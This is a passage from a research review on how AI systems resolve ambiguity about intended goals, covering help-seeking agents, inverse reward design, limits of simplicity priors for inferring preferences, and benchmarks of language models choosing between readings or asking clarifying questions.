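To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time using the test levels. The one given the raw images requested help in 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features requested help less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. An agent like this can't detect that "get the coin" and "go right" have diverged, because it has only represented one of them. This is a good argument for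 generating both candidates before asking anything.

The kind of help matters too. In this experiment, each answer supplied a single move and the agent then kept pursuing the same goal, whereas in the Aligned AI experiment one answer changed the goal for every later level.

Deciding when to ask is also hard in other settings. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 simulated environments. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that when mistakes can be irreversible, an agent that doesn't query its mentor constantly is, in general, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less often over time if the mentor's behavior belongs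 to a class that is simple enough to learn. As in "Knows What It Knows" learning, restricting the possible concepts makes a limited number of questions sufficient.

Noticing an ambiguity doesn't guarantee a good question. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark on which language models struggled to ask useful clarifying questions even when they had detected that a request was ambiguous. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask questions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They got better results by training detection and questioning together, rewarding a question according to how much the reply helped in predicting the right answer.

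A language model can also take the person's place. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*) described the mouse-and-cheese maze to GPT-4 and showed it examples of an agent's behavior. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's responses noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. The researchers then moved the cheese, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward function on its preferences. The reward function penalized running to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so GPT-4's preferences had in effect made the cheese the goal.

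The choice helped in most versions of the maze where the cheese had moved around a little during training. It didn't help where the cheese had always been in exactly the same place, probably because the agent resumed training on the original mazes, where both goals still earned the same reward and the better reward function gave it no reason to change. The CoinRun agent practiced on levels with moved coins, so the human answer could affect its behavior.

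In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) put the question in words instead of pictures. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it, and the demonstrations fit both explanations.

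Their method looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. The robot then tells the person what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's preferences better from these targeted requests than from random ones.

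Many features vary in any set of demonstrations, and most of them don't matter. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model's judgment of which features people are likely to care about as a prior, so that the robot doesn't waste questions on the others. This partly addresses Soares's worry about a system that spends weeks asking about wind patterns. The robot uses the prior to choose which ambiguities to raise with the person, who still decides whether the laptop matters.

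## Inverse reward design: a stated assumption about what the designer meant

Merker and colleagues' robot uses a prior hidden inside a language model, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) writes its prior out as a formula. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. In use, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function still gives lava some value, perhaps zero, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

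Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind. Taken literally, the function would leave no ambiguity to resolve, because it assigns a value to every situation.

### From the written reward to the intended one

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment, where "good" means good by the reward they really want. To state this exactly, describe each route by its features, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. The reward for a route is each count times a weight, added up. The formula uses these symbols:

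- v is the list of weights that Alice wrote.
- w is a candidate for the weights she intended.
- M is the training environment, without any rewards.
- φ(v) is the list of average feature counts that result when the robot follows v in M.
- w · φ(v) is the reward for that behavior under w.
- β is how good a designer Alice is. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one of the best.

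The likelihood is the probability that Alice would write v if she wanted w:

P(v | w, M) = exp(β × w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w · φ(v′)) over every reward v′ that she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With P(w) as the prior, the posterior is

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

The written weights affect the posterior only through φ(v), the behavior they produce in training. If M contains no lava, every φ has a lava count of zero, so the likelihood does not depend on the weight w gives to lava.

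Suppose the robot can reach the target on Alice's training map by crossing either eight cells of dirt or four of grass, and her reward sends it over the dirt. To keep the sum short, suppose also that β is 1 and that she could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. A dirt cell is worth −1 under every candidate.

| Intended value of grass | Intended value of lava | Prior | Chance that Alice writes her reward | Posterior |
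|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −20 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| −3 | +20 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| −1 | −20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −1 | +20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If grass is worth −3, the dirt route scores −8 and the grass route −12, so Alice writes the reward for the dirt route with probability e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²), or 0.98. Her reward therefore makes it 98% likely that she dislikes grass. The odds on lava remain even, as they were in the prior.

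Now the robot faces a new map, with a straight route over three cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over eight cells of dirt. The straight route is worth −23 if lava is bad and +17 if lava is good, while the detour is worth −8 either way. A robot that averaged its candidates, as the prudent agent in CoinRun did, would score the straight route at −3 and drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each plan by its lowest score under the remaining candidates, so it takes the detour.

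The method identifies the value Alice intended for grass by assuming that she chose well for the training map. Lava is new terrain, and the method can only detect that reward functions fitting the evidence equally well assign it different values. The robot therefore avoids the lava out of caution, without having learned that Alice wanted it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason.

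### Experiments in Lavaland

The researchers tested this on simulated maps called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The researchers compared how often the robot entered lava cells when it used inverse reward design and when it took the written reward literally.

In the first of four conditions, the robot had a separate feature for lava, as in the example above. In the second, it had two sensors that gave matching readings for every terrain in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. This is another form of complete correlation, because the training map cannot show which sensor's reading Alice wanted to reward. The robot headed for a target that both sensors identified as one, so it never had to choose between them. In both conditions it reliably avoided lava, while the literal robot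 often did not.

The other two conditions were harder because no feature represented lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the results resembled those of the simpler tests. When the reward instead used the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target cells, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target.

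Computing Z(w) exactly requires working out the robot's behavior under every reward Alice might have written, which is rarely feasible. One approximation uses only a sample of these rewards. The other works out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward and treats that behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

Adding a different constant to each candidate's rewards doesn't affect a planner that averages over candidates, but it can change which plan has the best worst case for the cautious planner. The researchers therefore had to pick a baseline to which every candidate gives the same value. Of the three they tried, the robot's typical behavior in training worked best, though they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. It also helped to take the worst case separately at each step of a route, since taking it once for the whole route requires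 a single sampled candidate that is pessimistic about every terrain.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot must already have: the set of rewards the designer chose from, a model of how it would act on each, and a prior over intended rewards. If the prior contains nothing close to the intended reward, the method can't find it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which terrain is described by its color values, and probably no linear reward would fit what Alice wants. They also admit that their model of designers' mistakes is simple. If lava had blocked the shortest route in training and Alice had forgotten to penalize it, the robot would treat her oversight as evidence that she didn't mind lava.

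### Why simple explanations are not enough

All of this relies on an assumption specific to designers. A general prior would be more convenient, and the obvious one is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether this prior could work for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do.

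They imagine an observer who knows a person's entire *policy*, π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and wants to know the person's reward function, R. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the person if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair that explains the person's policy π. This is true because we can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

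Many results of this kind disappear once simple explanations get a higher prior, but this one doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity) and consider four wrong pairs:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
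| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for others | Wants exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for others | Hates everything they do |
| The intended planner, applied to the negative of its input | The negative of the intended reward | Wants the opposite of what they want |

Running any pair's planner on its reward produces π, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for π. Another short addition turns the program for π into a program for any of the first three wrong pairs. These three pairs are therefore more complex than the simplest pair that produces π by at most a small constant. The fourth pair only adds two minus signs to the intended pair, so it is about as complex.

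The paper illustrates the fourth pair with a poker player who holds a full house and calls a confident opponent. The player may want the money and judge from the cards that the hand will win, or may want to flatter the opponent by losing and judge from the opponent's manner that the hand will lose. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. An observer who inspected the player's reasoning might be able to tell which reward was behind the call, but only if the observer knew what the symbols in that reasoning stood for.

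The theorem has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended pair is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Second, a small constant difference in length can have a large effect on probability. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the argument gives no reason to expect such a difference to favor the intended pair over its negative.

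The argument that simplicity actively favors the first three wrong pairs also requires the intended pair to be much more complex than they are, which is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and within one person from one occasion to the next. The paper considers other measures of complexity, such as one that includes running time, and finds that at least the first wrong pair remains among the simplest.

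### Simplicity as a prior over concepts

Labeling is behavior too, so the argument applies to the tank photographs. Four explanations fit the source labels: a careful annotator who means "tank", a careful annotator who means "sunny", and two contrary annotators who always answer wrongly and mean "no tank" or "not sunny". The label "yes" on a tank under cloud rules out both weather explanations. No further label can separate the other two, though they call for opposite classifiers. People rightly ignore the contrary annotator because of what they already know about annotators.

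If we assume that annotators are careful, simplicity can rank the concepts, but it may rank them wrongly. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MNIST-CIFAR images of digits and vehicles that Lee and colleagues later used to test DivDis. Four kinds of network learned to classify these images perfectly using only the digit, which is the simpler concept but the wrong one for anyone who wanted a vehicle classifier. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on the networks' answers, although a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy.

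The preference can persist even when complex features predict the label better. In another test, on artificial data, one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while several complex features each predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and misclassified about 5% of new examples. They had enough data to learn the complex features, and did so when the researchers removed the simple one.

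Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when more data overcomes this preference. They treat learning as an attempt to minimize

total cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the classifier's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the intended concept but costs 0.1 bits more per label. The intended concept becomes cheaper after 10,000 examples. Under complete correlation, the shortcut costs nothing extra per label, so it stays cheaper however many source examples there are.

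Marty and colleagues tested the theory on colored digits. The amount of data at which the theory predicted that networks would switch between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the amount at which they did.

Their experiments also include a case where simplicity helped. Some images carried watermarks from a large bank of patterns, and a network that memorized the patterns could predict the training labels better than one that recognized the digits. With a moderate amount of data, simplicity led the networks to rely on the digits, which was the intended concept. When trained on more data, they switched to the watermarks, a rule that would fail as soon as the watermarks changed.

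A preference for simplicity therefore helps discard convoluted rules, but it helps much less in choosing between two concepts that are both simple enough for people to have a word for them. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) describes a method for suppressing simple features, but warns that the simple feature may be the best one on some datasets. The method sets the amount of suppression by measuring errors on held-out data. If the two concepts are completely correlated in the source distribution, the held-out data would have to include labels from outside that distribution.

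### Modest assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number would be enough.

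Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried three assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who is always good at getting what they want looks the same as someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The researchers therefore added a second assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

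They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small grids, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them with random noise in their choices. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the possible reward an ideal planner would collect by following the inferred one:

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
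|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Biases unknown, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Biases unknown, but rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Biases unknown, with neither addition | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. The score rose from 2.6% to 86.4% under the weak assumption that people are roughly competent. The researchers still call their findings mixed, because a neural network is an inexact planner. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that ignored the biases, the score was higher for all six noiseless demonstrators but fell sharply for several of the noisy ones. They didn't test real people.

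*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, more accurate models consistently led to better inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that standard models tolerate some errors but are very sensitive to others, such as a slight mistake about how heavily a person discounts the future.

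Even a correct model of the person leaves some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard result that unlimited observation of an expert determines the reward only up to a "potential", which acts like a bonus that is added when the person enters a situation and subtracted when they leave it. These additions and subtractions cancel out as long as actions have the same consequences as before. This is why Skalse and Abate find the ambiguity harmless in the environment where the reward was learned, but can't guarantee that the learned reward will lead to good behavior in a new one, which is the difficulty Alice's robot had with lava.

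*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends the problem to evidence from people who are still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that they will eventually do about as well as possible, it can learn from their behavior only which action they prefer in each situation. The observer can bound the error in the inferred reward if it assumes that they choose better actions more often, by a specific formula.

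*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem for comparison data, which developers use to train chatbots. Suppose people pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time. They may think A is better, or they may think B is better but have a strong habit of picking answers that look like A. For any ranking of the answers, some set of habits reproduces the observed choices exactly. The paper concludes that more comparisons, a larger model or a Bayesian prior over rewards can't recover what people would prefer on reflection unless something else separates preferences from habits and inattention.

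Researchers can still put priors on both preferences and decision-making faults. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences together with faults such as lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. It starts with independent priors for the two but notes that they can trade off in the posterior, where more of one can make up for less of the other.

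A different kind of assumption is that people act partly to be understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, apply the idea to a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. If the person wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, but for the other shape it has to go at the side.

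Suppose the robot starts out 25% sure that the person wants the other shape, and the person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is simply building raises its estimate to 40%, because someone who wanted an L would have made that move half the time. The L is still more likely, so the robot finishes it. It would also have built an L if the person had put the block on top, so the person has no way to get the other shape. If the two goals had exactly the same best moves, such a robot would keep its prior after seeing any of them.

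A robot that instead assumes the person is trying to be understood infers that a block at the side means the other shape, because someone who wanted an L would have removed all doubt by putting the block on top. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step for tasks where people and robots can match each goal to a distinct action. Earlier critics objected that such a robot depends more on whether the person really is signaling. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, even when its model of the person is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the result.

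## Language models choosing between two readings of the same examples

A language model learns by predicting human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people want. This training may give it a usable prior over what people mean when they label examples. A tank detector lacks such a prior because photographs of woods contain no information about what armies want.

Researchers can test this without retraining the model by writing a prompt with labeled examples that fit two rules, then adding a new input on which the rules disagree. Suppose every positive review in the prompt ends with an exclamation mark and is labeled 1, while every negative review ends with a period and is labeled 0. The new review is "The soup was cold and the waiter laughed at us!" If the model answers 0, it has followed sentiment, and if it answers 1, it has followed punctuation. Both rules fit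 every example in the prompt, so the examples don't favor either answer.

If the prompt contains only examples that fit both readings, the model's answers show its default preference, which is a prior over concepts. If the prompt also states the rule, a person has already chosen the reading. The model can also query a person for a label or clarification, and the person then chooses by replying. In the last two cases, the information about what the user meant comes from the instruction or the reply, though it is easy to credit the model with knowing it.

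### Default preferences

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran the basic test on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. The base version, Davinci, was trained only to predict text. Text-Davinci-002 was also trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight with each label, and the researchers tested the models on 1,200 inputs for which the two rules gave different labels.

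When the example reviews fit both a sentiment rule and a punctuation rule, Davinci's answers followed sentiment 98.3% of the time and Text-Davinci-002's 99.1%. A preference for simpler features can't explain this, since the last character of a review is a much simpler feature than its sentiment. When the rival rule was whether a review came from the movie site IMDb or the business-review site Yelp, Davinci's answers followed sentiment 56.1% of the time and Text-Davinci-002's 92.4%.

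The models differed more on pairs of sentences, where the standard task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The examples also fit a rule about genre, such as government documents versus fiction. Davinci followed the genre rule 88.5% of the time and Text-Davinci-002 34.1%. For online comments, neither model had a clear preference between toxicity and alternative features such as the gender of the people mentioned.

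The instruction-trained model therefore tended to choose the concept that the dataset's creators intended. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training may have included similar tasks. If so, its prior partly reflects what researchers usually ask for. Si and colleagues also note that users could have meant either rule.

### Naming the concept

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the rule they didn't prefer. These are the shares of Text-Davinci-002's answers that followed that rule instead of sentiment:

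| Change to the prompt | Punctuation | Source of the review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| An instruction stating the rule | about 15% | 98.9% |
| Label words that hint at the rule | 3.4% | 99.5% |
| An explanation after each example | 49.5% | 73.6% |
| Eight of the 16 examples fit only this rule | 2.0% | 99.3% |

A short instruction to classify reviews by source almost completely reversed the model's preference. A similar instruction about punctuation changed only about one answer in seven. (Davinci made poor use of instructions in general. When told to classify reviews by source, it followed sentiment more often than before, 77.6% of the time instead of 56.1%.)

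In the last row, half of the labels in the prompt contradicted sentiment, yet 98% of the model's answers still followed it. By the arithmetic used earlier for the tanks, eight independent labels that are each right 95% of the time multiply the odds in favor of punctuation by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. Even an observer who began at a million to one in favor of sentiment would have switched to punctuation. So for this pair of rules, the model did not treat its preference as a prior and update it sensibly on the evidence.

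### People and models on the same tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave ambiguous tasks to people and models. Each sentence in their benchmark, AmbiBench, has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" contains an animal and an outdoor location. A prompt might label that sentence X, label "The director is in the museum" Y, and then ask for the label of a sentence about a hiker in a meadow. The instruction either named the feature that mattered or had the words "category withheld" in its place.

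Without the name, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Tamkin and colleagues describe this as choosing at random, but a strong preference can also produce an average of 50%. The prompt is the same whichever feature the researchers have in mind, and the hiker's label is X under one feature and Y under the other. Someone who always goes by location would therefore average 50% across the two tasks.

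A preference shows up only in the results for a single feature. People scored 100% when the intended feature was a negation, such as "was not". The same habit would have given the wrong answer every time the intended feature was the other one in those sentences, a proper noun. (Only 51 people took this test, or about eight or nine for each of the six features.)

When the instruction named the feature, people got perfect scores on five of the six tasks. The two best models, Text-Davinci-002 and its successor Text-Davinci-003, came close. The other models, including large ones without human-feedback training and small ones with it, did poorly because they couldn't reliably follow the instruction.

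In another test, the instruction never named the feature, but people and models saw up to 20 labeled sentences, one after another. Each sentence after the first had an even chance of separating the two features, so after eight sentences an ideal learner who knew the two features would be unsure which was intended less than 1% of the time. Every model fell well short of that. Text-Davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants, though Tamkin and colleagues caution that some participants may have been tired or distracted.

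Models can learn to handle such ambiguity better. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned Davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, and it caught up with Text-Davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous prompts didn't help.

The models could not always state a rule they used. The researchers showed the two best models 20 labeled sentences and asked them to name the withheld category. The models were sometimes right about religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four features. Users may learn more about which concept a model has picked up from its answers to inputs where the two concepts give different labels than from its own description.

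### Typical tasks and unusual users

If a model's preference usually matches what people want, it is evidence about what a new user wants. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who supply the ambiguous reviews want a sentiment classifier. A model that always follows sentiment is right about what those 95 want, but for the other five it gets every input on which the two readings disagree wrong.

Those five people also have to supply labels to correct the model, while the 95 typical users don't. By the same arithmetic, a model that starts at 19 to 1 against punctuation only reaches even odds after one label on a disagreement input, and favors punctuation after a second.

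The default can also depend on details that the user never thought about. Tamkin and colleagues gave Text-Davinci-002 two examples of commands for creating storage on Amazon's cloud service. Both were for people with Japanese names and put the storage in Japan. For a new person, the model could keep using Japan or choose a region to suit the name. It chose another region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name from the new person's group made the model nearly perfect on other names from that group, but a user who didn't notice the ambiguity would have had no reason to add one.

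Even irrelevant examples can change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a Russian question that was meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples in the prompt, the model said how many eggs a crow lays. With one example, about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. With two, it gave the incubation time. This is a single anecdote, but it is a reason not to treat a model's first reading as a settled view of what people mean.

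Sometimes there is no typical intention to rely on. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a request to choose between two students for a scholarship, one with better grades and the other with greater financial need. The choice depends on whether the scholarship is based on merit or need, which the user hasn't specified. If the model picks a student anyway, it has to use a criterion of its own, which the user may not see. It could instead ask which criterion applies, but the user would have to wait for a decision.

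### Choosing what to ask about

A model can also use what it learned in pretraining to identify useful examples to label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022), using image models and one text model, RoBERTa. They trained each model on a few labeled examples, then repeatedly added labels for the inputs on which it was least confident. For comparison, they trained the same models on randomly chosen inputs.

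On Waterbirds, choosing which inputs to label raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points for the same number of labels. It also needed only a fifth of the labels to match the final accuracy of random choice. The gains on the other three datasets were smaller. On Amazon product reviews, the only text dataset, accuracy rose by about one point.

Performance on Waterbirds improved because the model selected birds on mismatched backgrounds for labeling much more often than random choice would have. Image models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own inputs, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that bird type and background were much easier to separate in the pretrained models' internal features, which may be why these models were uncertain when the two conflicted.

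Pretraining helped the model detect that the concepts diverged, but the intended one was identified from the dataset's labels. The experiment also used the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which is an easier problem than one with complete correlation.

### Current models

As of late 2026, models still vary widely in which reading they choose by default, and instructions work well for some concepts and poorly for others. When a request leaves out important facts, even the strongest models usually fail if they guess. Asking questions helps a great deal but doesn't fully make up for the missing facts.

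A test much like HappyFaces shows how much the defaults vary. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, wrote the name of one object across a picture of another and asked models which option best described the image. The models were open-weight vision-language models, which take images and text as input. People chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, Gemma-4-12B 93.4% and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5% depending on the model's size. The models' probabilities for their answers also did not reflect the conflict, so they would be a poor warning that an image had two readings.

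Four models examined in detail chose the text more than 98% of the time when the prompt named it, and the object at least 96% of the time when the prompt named that instead. But when one picture partly covered another and the prompt asked for the one in the background, the same models chose it only 54% to 68% of the time.

Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the features that were hard to select by instruction were also hard to recover from the visual information that reaches the language model. An instruction can select a concept only if the model represents it. The CoinRun agent had the same problem, because its internal features left out the coin.

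Examples rarely worked, even when they were unambiguous. Five examples of choosing the text raised the rate at which Gemma-4-12B chose it from 6.6% to 39.1%, far below what a plain instruction achieved. Five examples of choosing the upper of two pictures led the smaller Gemma-4-E4B to choose the lower one 95% of the time.

The evidence on the strongest models comes from ambiguous requests rather than classification. In the two-rule test, both readings fit the examples, and one reply is enough to choose between them. But a request for a plan or a program may leave out facts that the model cannot guess. The user's reply then has to add information, and the number of possible readings has no clear limit.

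A language model may recognize that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time, but they also flagged many clear ones. When given only the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

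Su and Cardie tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. The models' answers were right 46% of the time on ambiguous questions and 54% on clear ones. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, these figures rose to 55% and 67%, but the models asked even fewer questions.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An operator knew facts that were missing from the request. Without those facts, the models' first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the models had all the facts from the start, the range was 5% to 28%.

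The models could also question the operator, but they weren't very good at finding out what mattered. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that would make no difference. This is a mild form of Soares's worry about irrelevant questions.

People's answers were also often incomplete. In Zhou's sessions with 19 participants, 43% of replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the operator left it out only 7% of the time before Zhou adjusted it to behave more like the participants. Tests with an unadjusted simulated user may therefore overstate how much asking a question helps.

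That caution applies to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, who gave nine models 100 programming tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Each model questioned a simulated client before writing any code, and another model checked the client's replies for accuracy and completeness. The researchers tried two of the models with different amounts of information:

| Information about the client's requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
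|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

A task counts as passed only if the finished software passed every test. By asking questions, the models closed a little more than half of the gap in pass rate between working from an incomplete request and working from complete requirements. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

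The models sometimes misunderstood requirements even after the client had fully explained them during questioning. When Li and colleagues tested the models on these requirements, they got 3% to 6% wrong, depending on the model. The models were instructed to clarify important details, so these results don't show whether they would have asked on their own.

A model can also avoid the choice by answering every reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts a model to list up to five interpretations of a question and answer each one. The user then picks the answer that fits what they meant, as with keeping both heads in ACE. This works well for a question like "Who played Annie?", where three names fit on one line. It would work less well for the Upwork jobs, since each paid at least $4,000 and the client wanted only one program.
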